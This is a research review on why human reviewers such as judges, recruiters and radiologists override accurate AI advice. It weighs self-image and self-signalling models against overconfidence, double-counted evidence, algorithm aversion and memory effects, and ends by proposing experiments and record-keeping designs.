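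This result is evidence against a large self-signalling effect but doesn't rule out a modest one. The data are consistent with the bracelet raising donations by up to 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely donations varied between students). Making reliance on AI visible reduced it by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, according to a rough calculation from Almog's published standard errors. The bracelet test could therefore have missed a self-signalling effect about as large as the social one.

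It is also unclear what the bracelet reminded people of. If it helped a student remember what he gave, it would strengthen his motive to signal to himself. But if it also reminded him that he had given reluctantly, it would weaken that motive, and the two effects could cancel out.

The published version, *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt* (2020), reports a second experiment with bracelets, which also found no self-signalling. It is closer to a reviewer's situation because it involved an ability, with participants competing at push-ups. According to Bénabou and Henkel, participants who learned how they compared with others changed their views to suit themselves on how well push-ups measure fitness and how much fitness mattered to them. Van der Weele and von Siemens concluded that such rationalizations are an easy substitute for self-signalling. A reviewer could do the same by accepting "bear"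 and telling herself that nobody could have recognized the animal in such a blurred picture.

Other results are more favourable to the model. Cueva and Dessí (2010), in *Charitable Giving and Self-Signaling*, found that making self-image more salient could more than double donations among people with medium self-confidence, and that giving rose and then fell with self-confidence, as the model predicts. They made self-image salient by showing people what others had publicly said they donated, which may also have set an example to follow. Van der Weele and von Siemens looked for a similar pattern among students, excluding those who donated very often or never. Average gifts were almost the same, at €7.87 from those who kept the bracelet and €7.71 from the others.

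Dubé and colleagues (2017) found support for self-signalling in a large field experiment. They texted customers of a Chinese mobile phone company offers of discounted cinema tickets and promised a donation to charity for each ticket sold. When the donation was very small, bigger discounts increased sales. With a moderate donation, sales rose and then fell as the discount grew. The self-signalling explanation is that a big discount makes the purchase poor evidence of generosity, so buyers feel less good about themselves. In a follow-up survey, fewer people gave feeling good about themselves as a reason to buy when the discount was larger.

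The most direct evidence on memory comes from Hong and colleagues (2019). They showed people the chances of success for twenty projects and let them spend money on each one, although spending didn't change the chances. Two weeks later, participants decided how much they would pay to continue each project. Some knew from the start that they would see only their earlier spending when they made this decision, while others knew that they would also see the original chances. Those who expected to see only their spending spent more, especially on the better projects. They were using the money to remind themselves how good each project was once they had forgotten its chances. This supports the idea that people plan around forgetting, but they may be less willing or able to leave themselves such reminders about their own ability than about the quality of a project.

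Bottan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much people value self-image compared with social image by asking a large sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices about their income relative to other people's. In the study's preferred estimates, people valued self-image at most 19% as much as social image. Bénabou and Henkel think the design may underestimate self-image and overestimate social image. Income is also easier for others to admire than a private decision about a photograph. Still, the study, like Grossman's experiment, gives some reason to doubt that self-image causes more overrides than an audience does.

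### Does help from AI threaten self-image?

Several recent experiments have looked at how help from AI makes people feel about themselves. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked people to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions participants asked ChatGPT for help, and in others ChatGPT stepped in unasked. The researchers then measured self-threat, the feeling that something has challenged one's sense of being a good or successful person.

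Across two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, people felt more threatened by help they hadn't asked for, and this went with less willingness to accept it. In the first experiment, which also included a human colleague, people found help they had asked for more threatening from ChatGPT than from the colleague. In the second, it made no significant difference whether the AI offered help and waited for an answer or went ahead by itself. These results could matter for oversight, because reviewing software often displays its recommendation whether or not the reviewer wants it.

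However, the participants only imagined the help. They had no answer of their own to defend and lost nothing by rejecting it. They also expected the AI to perform worse when its help was unsolicited, which may partly explain why they rejected it. Harari and Amir accept that a loss of control or autonomy could have contributed as well. Preparing a presentation for a client also involves an audience, so even the feeling of threat may partly concern what other people would think.

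Harari and Amir cite Diebel and colleagues (2024), who found that unsolicited support from an AI can lower people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI shows a lot of knowledge. In the self-signalling model, reviewers become less likely to override to protect their image as the AI's advantage over them grows. Both could be true, because a doctor might feel less competent beside a much better AI and still accept its diagnosis, since overriding it would do too much harm.

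Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a clean test, but neither is one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used six tasks that differed in whether the outcome was relevant to the participant's identity and whether it affected other people. Participants chose which AI adviser to consult, if any, and which to let act for them. Those choices show which advisers people are willing to use, but not whether they would reject a particular answer they thought was probably right.

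*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied an AI that sometimes withheld its advice. Experts who received advice throughout became less willing to accept it over time. The number of disagreements an expert had faced did not predict how much advice they accepted later, and the decline was, if anything, larger among those who had faced fewer. This counts against the simple idea that each contradiction adds to a reviewer's resentment or need to defend herself. It is weaker evidence about self-signalling, because the experiment didn't vary how much the task reflected on the experts' ability.

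Researchers could also test the role of self-image with self-affirmation. In an experiment on credit cards in Indonesia, Bursztyn and colleagues (2018) asked some bank customers to describe a recent experience that had made them proud. This raised their self-esteem and reduced their demand for a "platinum" card that offered the same benefits as a plainer one. If reviewers override to reassure themselves, writing about something they are proud of might make them more willing to accept an AI's answer. No study found so far has tried this with AI advice. Bénabou and Henkel warn that researchers still debate how well self-affirmation works. The self-signalling model also predicts a hill-shaped relationship between confidence and overriding, so a boost in confidence could make some insecure reviewers override more.

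### The missing experiment

A clean experiment could use the placebo from Exley and Kessler. Every reviewer would choose between an AI's answer about a picture and a competing answer. In one group, the competing answer would be the reviewer's own. In the other, it would be another participant's answer about the same picture, shown with that participant's confidence in it. A reviewer who gives up someone else's answer learns nothing about her own skill at judging pictures. Software would pay everyone through anonymous codes, so no one could connect a choice with a person.

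People might favour their own answers for reasons unrelated to self-image, such as having noticed a detail that they can't put into words. The experiment would therefore also need to change what reviewers expect to remember. Before starting, all reviewers would learn that they would get a private note a month later. Half would be told that it would show only how often they had kept the competing answer, and the rest that it would also show how likely they had thought that answer was to be right. In the self-signalling model, expecting the second note would reduce costly overrides among people judging their own answers, because the note would later remind them of their doubts. It should have little effect on people judging a stranger's answers. Comparing these two groups would also show whether expecting the second note made both more careful.

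Measuring reviewers' beliefs would itself weaken the motive that the experiment is meant to detect, because a reviewer who has to state that she is 30% sure of "dog" is more likely to remember her doubt later. The experimenter could limit this problem by collecting confidence ratings in only a few randomly chosen rounds and paying people for accurate ratings.

The experiment could also use Grossman's idea of varying the chance that a choice counts. After giving her first answer and seeing the AI's, a reviewer would learn whether the round was certain to count towards her bonus or had only a one-in-three chance. Someone who cared only about being right would make the same choice in both cases, since the AI's answer would be just as likely to be correct. A self-signaller would override more often when the round was unlikely to count, because protecting her self-image would then cost her only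 a third as much in expected bonus.

If reviewers varied as much as the freelancers in Almog's experiment, such a study would need nearly 500 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of four percentage points, half the effect of visibility on Upwork. Testing whether the note affected people judging their own answers differently from people judging a stranger's would take almost 4,000 people, split into four equal groups.

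## Other reasons reviewers reject good advice

The studies of bail judges, hiring managers and radiologists that Almog cites did not measure how people wanted to see themselves or be seen by others. All three suggest that many of the professionals misjudged the evidence, and someone who misjudges the evidence will override an AI whether or not she cares about her image.

### Private information, real and imagined

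If a patient's notes mention a persistent cough, which makes pneumonia more likely than cancer, a radiologist may be right to override software that was given only the X-ray. But a reviewer who mistakenly thinks she has useful information will override the software just as readily.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, distinguished the two using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

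Some judges override the algorithm because they are more lenient than its designers, which isn't a sign of poor judgement. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the rate of misconduct among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The economists had to estimate this rate, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges more or less by chance within each shift, so the results of the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone, give a good idea of how the other judges' detainees would have behaved.

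By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

Image concerns alone would not produce that last result. Suppose a judge followed the algorithm in most cases and overrode it in a few random ones to show her independence. Her results would fall between the algorithm's and those of random release. To do worse than random, she has to detain people who are safer than average, which suggests she is wrong about who is dangerous. Image concerns could still explain why she acts on her own view instead of the algorithm's. She might also have other aims, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime,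 and the more accurate judges tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

To find out whether judges had useful private information, the economists built a second algorithm that imitated judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so whatever else they were considering helped. The worse judges did less well than their imitations, and they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the pretrial report, such as a threat to a witness. In a survey, the worse judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

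The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, which is compatible with signalling. Skilled people should have more reason to show their independence, but unskilled people disagree with an algorithm more often. In the earlier example from Weitzner's model, where the algorithm is right 70% of the time, skilled workers override it in 34% of all cases and unskilled workers in 36%.

Recruiters show a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem at these firms. Among workers whose jobs had ended, half had left within 99 days. After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

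The economists then compared how often the 445 recruiters made exceptions to the test, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. For each standard deviation by which a recruiter made more exceptions, new workers stayed 6% to 7% less time. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they noticed something the test had missed, those who made the most should have had the hires who stayed longest.

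Recruiters sometimes passed over a better-rated applicant and hired that person in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green and yellow applicants whom recruiters had passed over for a red one stayed in the job 12% to 14% longer than the red one. The economists also found no sign that the exceptions were more productive while they stayed. They couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have resulted from green applicants turning the job down. But the result held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

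Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. In their model, a single term covers everything that sways a recruiter but doesn't benefit the firm, such as a liking for people with similar interests or too much faith in an interview. A recruiter's wish to think of herself as a good judge of character would fall under the same term, and no one could separate it from the rest using the hiring records. The recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

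### Counting the same evidence twice

Court and hiring records show people's decisions but not their beliefs. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability that each patient had certain conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

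The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. The AI's estimates made them more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure.

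Overriding the AI to protect one's image can't explain why radiologists became less accurate after seeing its advice. A radiologist who overrides the AI for that reason gives the answer she would have given alone, so she misses the benefit of the advice but is as accurate as she would have been without it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to errors in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. They describe this with a formula that uses log odds, a way of writing probabilities that allows separate pieces of evidence to be added together:

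log odds after seeing the AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from her own reading

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both her own reading (d) and the AI's evidence (b), and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In the version of the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26.

They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 30% chance of it. If the AI has detected nothing that she missed, her estimate should stay at 30%. If she counts its estimate as separate evidence, hers rises to 62%. Even if she gives the AI's evidence only 0.26 of full weight, hers rises to 38%, so an uncertain estimate from the AI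 can mislead a radiologist who doesn't trust it much.

The same error can make a reviewer reject good advice. Suppose that half of patients have the condition, the AI estimates a 70% chance that this patient has it, and the radiologist estimates 20%. If the AI's estimate already accounts for everything she can see, the right answer is 70%. If she instead treats her own reading as independent evidence and combines it with the AI's estimate, she gets 37% and overrides the AI because she sincerely believes the condition is probably absent.

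Giving the AI too little weight would not on its own have made radiologists less accurate, because moving too little in the right direction still brings them closer to the right answer. The researchers therefore needed double counting to explain the harm. Image concerns might partly explain why b was so low, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. It also doesn't show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. In a survey, only 16% of them said the AI was inaccurate.

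Some of the radiologists could also win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the effect of AI assistance was not significantly different for them. If people were knowingly giving up accuracy to protect their image, a reward for accuracy should have made them do this less often. But the result is only weak evidence against image concerns, because the bonus depended on accuracy across all of a radiologist's cases and a single override barely changed the chance of winning it.

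### Overconfidence and the reluctance to accuse

A reviewer may be right 60% of the time in a certain kind of case but believe she is right 90% of the time. When she disagrees with an AI that is right 85% of the time, she will keep her own answer. She does this because she wants to be right, so she will do it whether or not anyone is watching.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true or deceptive. People usually do no better than chance at this task. Next to each statement, participants saw a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

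Even in the 89% group, participants on average rated their own performance slightly above the AI's. Across both groups, those who rated themselves more highly also deviated more from the AI's verdicts. On a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people in the 89% group scored 0.76 and the AI alone scored 0.90, so they would have done better by copying it.

On a 100-point scale, participants moved the AI's verdicts of deception 19 points towards truth on average, but moved its verdicts of truth only 5 points towards deception. They also moved verdicts of deception further when the AI was more confident in them. Some of this is built into the scale, because a person who ignored the AI and always chose the midpoint would move its most confident verdicts furthest. But that should apply equally to verdicts of truth, and the size of people's adjustments to those did not depend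 on the AI's confidence.

Overconfidence can explain why participants rejected the AI's verdicts, but not why they did so mainly when it classified someone as lying. A person who overrates her ability to spot lies, or who wants to seem independent, should reject verdicts of honesty as well as verdicts of lying. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason not to, and that calling someone a liar has social consequences for the accuser.

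The second suggestion is close to an image concern, but about fairness or kindness instead of competence. The participants were judging strangers who would never learn the verdict, so any discomfort about accusing someone was probably mostly private. A participant might have thought the AI was right but not wanted to be someone who calls a stranger a liar. The experiment can't distinguish this reluctance from a sincere belief that the statement was true.

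### Seen errors and a taste for control

Reviewers may also turn against an AI after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Dietvorst and colleagues described this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, and Agarwal and colleagues compare the low weight that radiologists gave the AI to it.

A single error should matter little when the AI has a long record. If it was right in 85 of its first 100 cases and then makes a mistake, its success rate falls to 84%. A reviewer who reacts as though it had fallen to 60% will start to keep her own answers when she is only 65% sure of them. She may forgive her own mistakes much more readily.

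The bail study offers some related evidence. Judges sometimes heard a case in which police had arrested a different defendant for a serious violent offence while that person was free before trial. The case gave them almost no information about the next defendant, but the less accurate judges then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. However, they were reacting to an alarming event, not specifically to an error by the algorithm. This explanation also can't apply where people never find out about errors.

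Other reviewers may want to make the decision themselves. Like someone protecting her self-image, such a reviewer knowingly gives up some accuracy, but she does so because she values making the choice, regardless of what she might later infer from it about her ability. In the experiment proposed in the previous section, a reviewer who disliked being directed by a machine might reject the AI's answer even when the alternative was a stranger's. The evidence for this motive among reviewers is thin. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites two earlier papers to support the idea that some people prefer to receive advice every time and judge it on their own terms, but its own experiment tested something else.

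### The effort of weighing advice

A reviewer who receives advice has to read it, compare it with her own view and decide which to believe. After doing this many times, she may stop bothering and keep her first answer. This is the reverse of approval fatigue, where tired people accept whatever the AI proposes. Which happens may depend on whether it takes less effort to keep one's own answer or to click "approve".

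The October 2026 abstention experiment tested this idea with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. One group received AI advice every time. The researchers told the other group at the start that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful. It then gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions, but the researchers had chosen those two at random. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer.

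Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills most highly, the acceptance rate was 53% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, it was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's responses to abstention depended on how skilled they believed they were, since the accuracy of their first answers did not predict those responses.

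At the start, self-rated experts in both groups accepted the AI's correction about 60% of the time when their first answer was wrong. Acceptance later fell to 41% among those who kept receiving advice, and rose slightly to 67% among those for whom the AI had abstained. All the advice was sound and nobody received feedback, so the decline can't have been a reaction to seeing the AI make mistakes.

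The self-rated experts also reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others reported no difference. Abstention raised the experts' acceptance by 15 percentage points, but the reduction in effort accounted for only about 2 of those points. Either most of the increase had another cause, or the questions, which participants answered only after they had finished, measured effort poorly.

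The groups also differed in the advice they received on two decisions. The AI abstained for one group and advised the other to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked an equally good one. Self-rated experts may have grown tired of advice to change answers that were already fine. But this explanation fits poorly with the earlier finding that the number of disagreements did not predict their acceptance of advice.

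Self-image may have played some part, because people might want to protect their belief that they are experts. An AI that leaves some decisions to the user might seem less threatening to that belief. But the AI's abstention did not change how confident people were in their own answers.

### Telling the causes apart

Concern for self-image may produce some of these other causes. In the IQ experiments described earlier, people took good news about their ability more seriously than bad news. A radiologist who does the same will remember the tumours she caught better than those she missed, and come to overrate herself. When she later overrides the AI, she sincerely believes she is right, but her concern for her self-image caused the override by changing her beliefs months earlier. She might also remember the AI's mistakes more clearly than her own because they give her a reason not to listen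 to it. Evidence that overconfident people reject advice therefore doesn't rule out self-image as the underlying cause.

A reviewer's honest mistake about her own ability should disappear once she has seen enough results, but a belief she wants to hold may return as her memory of the bad news fades. This happened within a month in Zimmermann's experiment.

The table below shows how each cause should affect the number of overrides when only one condition changes. It assumes the AI is usually right when it and the reviewer disagree. Feedback means the reviewer learns who was right, and ego relevance is how much the task seems to reflect on her ability.

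Visibility distinguishes social image from all the other causes, so Almog's experiments are good evidence for it. Whether visibility increases or reduces overrides depends on the audience, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were more likely to follow advice to detain when they were about to face re-election. Varying the stakes is less useful for telling the causes apart, because several of them should lead to fewer overrides when the stakes are higher. Ego relevance should affect both self-image and motivated overconfidence, so telling them apart still requires the confidence estimates described in the previous section.

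| Cause of overrides | More feedback | Reliance becomes visible | Higher stakes | More ego relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest overconfidence | Fewer | No change | No change | No change |
| Motivated overconfidence | Fewer at first, then a return | No change | Perhaps fewer, as false beliefs do more harm | More |
| Counting shared evidence twice | Slowly fewer | No change | No change | No change |
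| Real private information | No change | No change | No change, or more if she looks for further information | No change |
| Taste for control | No change | No change | Fewer | No change |
| Harsh reaction to a seen error | More after each AI error | No change | Perhaps more, as errors are more alarming | No change |
| Effort of weighing advice | Little change | No change | Fewer | No change |
| Social image | Little change, unless observers see the results too | More if observers look down on reliance, fewer if they admire it | Fewer, unless her reputation is also more at stake | More, if observers take reliance as a sign of low ability |
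| Self-image | Slowly fewer, but more if a very secure reviewer starts to doubt herself | No change | Fewer, unless her pride grows with the stakes | More, except among very secure reviewers |

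## Where the assumption of costly self-deception fails

A radiologist who wants to believe she is good at reading scans can override the AI or forget the cases in which it corrected her. Economic models of self-image assume that both have a downside for her, which limits how much she does either. The size of that downside depends on how the work is organised, and AI assistance changes it.

### What forgetting costs

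The assumption goes back to *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002). In that model, a person gets either bad news about her ability or no news, which counts as good. She can lower λ, the chance that she later remembers the bad news, but she can't invent pleasant memories. In the 2011 model, λ is instead the chance that she remembers the state of mind behind an act.

If she makes no effort either way, λ stays at its natural rate. Moving it away from that rate has a cost, M(λ). To forget more, she may avoid people who remind her of a failure, drink more than she would like, or hunt for reasons why a critic was incompetent. Remembering more than usual also takes effort, such as keeping notes. For their calculations, Bénabou and Tirole use this function:

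M(λ) = a(1 − ln λ) + b(1 − ln(1 − λ))

The parameter a measures how hard it is to forget bad news, and b how hard it is to remember it. The cost is lowest when the probability of remembering, λ, is at its natural rate of a/(a + b), and only the cost above that minimum matters. If a is 3 and b is 1, a person naturally remembers bad news 75% of the time. The added cost of lowering that to 50% is 0.5, to 25% is 2.2, and to 10% is 4.8. The cost of forgetting with certainty would be infinite.

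She chooses λ to maximise:

λ × (payoff if she remembers) + (1 − λ) × (payoff if she forgets) − M(λ)

Forgetting bad news about herself can leave a person better or worse off than remembering it, because she will make later decisions with a rosier view of herself. Suppose half of trainee radiologists do badly in a practice test. If they study, those who did badly have a 40% chance of passing the real exam, and the others have an 80% chance. Passing is worth 100 to each trainee, and the burden of studying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Thinking ahead, a trainee with a 40% chance wants to study whenever the burden is below 40. But when the time comes, she gives future benefits only three quarters of their weight, so she studies only if the burden is below 30.

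If she has forgotten the bad result and believes her chance is 80%, she studies whenever the burden is below 60. This helps her when the burden is 35, because she does worthwhile work that she would have put off, but it hurts her when the burden is 55, because the work is worth only 40. Over the whole range of burdens, the harm is four times the benefit, so she prefers to remember even if forgetting takes no effort.

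Now suppose that she always forgets bad results and knows it. She then can't infer anything from having no memory of one, so she puts her chance at 60%. She studies if the burden is 45 or less, which carries little risk of overconfidence, so she is better off forgetting a bad result. Either honesty or denial can therefore be self-sustaining in the same person. In this example denial leaves her worse off on average, because after a good result she can't be sure she did well, so she studies less than she should.

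Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who simply enjoy a good opinion of themselves. Such a person's payoff is the value of the decisions she makes with her self-view, plus the pleasure that view gives her. Making good decisions gives her a reason to want the truth about herself, but the pleasure may give her a reason to avoid it.

In both versions of the model, the person who holds the flattering belief also gives something up for it. The 2011 model has no M(λ), because λ is fixed, but the person who wants the good self-view still makes the sacrifice. Applied to a reviewer, the model treats the accuracy she gives up by overriding as her own loss.

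### How AI assistance changes the price

The table sets out five features of AI-assisted work that break with this assumption.

| Feature of the work | Price of a flattering self-view | Effect on overriding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall on a patient or defendant | Lower | More | Inference from the models |
| The reviewer never learns the right answer | Lower | More, usually in the sincere belief that she is right | Experiments on IQ feedback, none with AI advice |
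| The AI has a known error rate or gives no reasons | Lower | More if she uses this to dismiss its answer, fewer if she uses it to excuse agreeing | Inference from the models |
| She later remembers the AI's answer as her own | Lower | Fewer | Indirect and mixed experiments |
| She sees a log of her first answers, the AI's advice and the results | Higher | Fewer | Inference, with one related experiment on learners |

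### Errors that someone else pays for

The trainee's overconfidence wastes her own evenings. When a qualified radiologist overrates herself and misreads a scan, the patient bears most of the harm. The radiologist therefore has less to gain from good decisions, but she enjoys thinking well of herself just as much.

She also loses less by overriding to protect her self-image. In the earlier worked example, reviewers with a self-view of 50% override the AI in 67% of disagreements if they feel the whole harm of a mistake as their own. If they feel only half of it, they override every time, just as they would if mistakes did half as much harm. But each mistake still harms patients as much as before, and the number of right answers in 600 disagreements falls from 300 to 240.

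No study found so far has varied who bears the consequences of errors while measuring overrides made to protect self-image. The inference may also be too pessimistic about professionals. A doctor who harms a patient may feel far worse than a trainee who has wasted an evening, and the patient may sue. A doctor who wants to see herself as caring also has a self-image reason to get the answer right.

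### Decisions whose outcome stays unknown

In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, the working paper behind the 2022 article mentioned earlier, Drobner (2020) tested how people treat bad news when nothing will contradict a flattering belief. Two hundred people in Munich did fifteen IQ-style puzzles and estimated their rank in a random group of four. Half of them then heard that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and half that they never would. Next, everyone found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and revised their estimate.

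Drobner compared these revisions with what Bayes' rule required. The figures below show how closely the two moved together. A value of 1 means people revised in step with the strength of the evidence, and 0 means the strength made no difference.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Would never learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Would learn their rank | 0.53 | 0.65 |

People who would never learn their rank lowered their estimates after bad news, but by roughly a third of a place however strong the evidence was. After bad news, they also rated the test as less important for study and work. Those about to learn their rank showed no clear sign of doing this.

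The overall bias was small. Among people who would never learn their rank, the average final estimate was 2.38, where 1 is the highest rank. The estimate under Bayes' rule was 2.42, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran the analysis and got the same results. But when they excluded people who had made a basic error in revising their estimates, several of the main findings were no longer statistically significant, possibly because the sample was smaller.

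Other evidence supports this. Drobner lists fifteen studies from psychology and neuroscience in which people estimated their chances of future events, such as illness, and the experiment could not reveal whether those events would happen. In fourteen of the studies, people gave good news more weight than bad.

Getting results often may not help a reviewer if the results come late. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, told people their true rank in a reasoning test four weeks after giving them hints about it. Participants still gave unfavourable hints less weight than favourable ones, and those who thought the test reflected on them also showed self-serving memory. Many biopsy results and court outcomes take at least four weeks.

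If these findings carry over to AI advice, a radiologist who never learns the diagnosis will discount software output that contradicts her reading and sincerely believe she is right.

### Excuses for ignoring the AI

Bénabou and Tirole observe that a researcher who receives a harsh report on a paper will look hard for signs that the critic has poor taste or favours a rival theory. A hospital reviewer who wants to dismiss an AI's reading of a scan has less searching to do. If the hospital has told her that the software is wrong 15% of the time, she can suppose that this scan is one of the errors. If the software gives no reasons, she can't check that supposition and can go on believing it. In the 2002 model, this corresponds to a lower value of *a*, the difficulty of putting bad news out of mind.

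The excuse is also sometimes true. In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 35% of its disagreements with a poor reviewer, so she will remember times when she was right to ignore it. Hiding the error rate would not solve the problem, because she needs it to judge when to override the AI.

The same features can also give people an excuse to agree with the AI. A radiologist may tell herself that the software detected a pattern no human eye could see, so agreeing with it is no evidence about her skill. She then has no need to override it and may not check it carefully. Whether an opaque AI leads to more or less overriding therefore depends on which excuse its users adopt, and no study found so far has measured this.

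### Remembering the AI's answer as one's own

The self-signalling model assumes that a reviewer who accepts the AI's answer later remembers deferring to it. If she instead sometimes remembers the answer as her own, and this false memory doesn't change how she sees herself, then accepting it threatens her self-image less.

In the worked example with a self-view of 50%, poor reviewers stop overriding once they count the AI's answers as their own more than half the time, because this self-deception is easy enough to replace overriding. The share of disagreements that end in an override then falls from 67% to 50%, and accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. Good reviewers keep overriding because it still raises their opinion of themselves. They would also stop if counting the AI's answers as their own left them nearly certain of their ability.

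Good evidence shows that people lose track of what came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each one. Participants had a chatbot's help with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

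People made the most mistakes when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. If the idea came from the chatbot and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly remembering where the idea came from were 95% lower than if the person had done both. For example, someone who was right 95% of the time about work done entirely alone would be right slightly less than half the time about this mixed work. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered the source of the ideas by 12%.

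These odds count mistakes in both directions, including the unflattering one of crediting the chatbot with one's own idea. Choosing between "dog" and "bear" also leaves a different memory from writing a sentence. A reviewer who typed "dog" before seeing the AI's answer may remember doing so, since people usually remember what they produced themselves better than what they read. Reviewers seem more likely to misremember the AI's answer as their own in workplaces where it is on the screen from the start, because they may never form a separate answer.

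Evidence on whether people take credit for the AI's help is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a language model. The help raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. They were rating a joint performance, so some may have overestimated the AI rather than themselves. By contrast, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received advice from a generative AI became more confident in the AI and did not credit themselves with everything they had learned. They also became more confident in the task at hand, but this did not seem to change how they rated themselves in other settings.

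The largest of these studies measured confidence when the AI was wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

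Without money at stake, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the answers right, and people who could consult one got 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one cost ten cents, confidence was still nearly twice as high with the AI (74) as without it (38).

These people were confident in their answers but not necessarily in themselves, since someone who trusts an AI may take no credit for what it tells her. The result in the paper's title may matter more for self-image. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without an AI and 6% with one. In the last, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, the shares were 35% and 1%. A person who writes "I don't know" leaves evidence of her doubt that she may come across later.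 People with the AI rarely left such evidence, which may have made it easier to forget how little they had known. This effect on memory is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants what they remembered.

In the fourth experiment, people with ten-cent stakes consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions and answered 16% correctly, compared with 5.3 questions and 11% for people without stakes. Even a small personal loss from errors made people more careful with AI advice, although the experiment can't show whether they were deceiving themselves less.

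### One record, two readers

Charles Darwin immediately wrote down any fact that went against his theories, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Bénabou and Tirole treat this as a way of committing oneself to honesty, since it makes the facts harder to forget later. A hospital can get the same effect with software that stores a radiologist's first reading, the AI's advice and the eventual diagnosis, and shows them to her every month.

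The first reading is the most important part of that record because it lets a radiologist learn how often she was right when she and the AI disagreed, whether or not she overrode it. If her first reading isn't recorded, she never finds out how good it was when she accepts the AI's advice, so she can demonstrate her skill only by overriding.

Let g be the chance that the record settles whether her judgement is good or poor. What she can gain from overriding then becomes:

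(1 − λ) · (1 − g) · s · [self-view after overriding − self-view after accepting]

In the worked example, a reviewer could gain at most 0.4. If g is 50%, the maximum gain falls to 0.2, less than the 0.3 a poor reviewer loses by overriding, so poor reviewers stop overriding.

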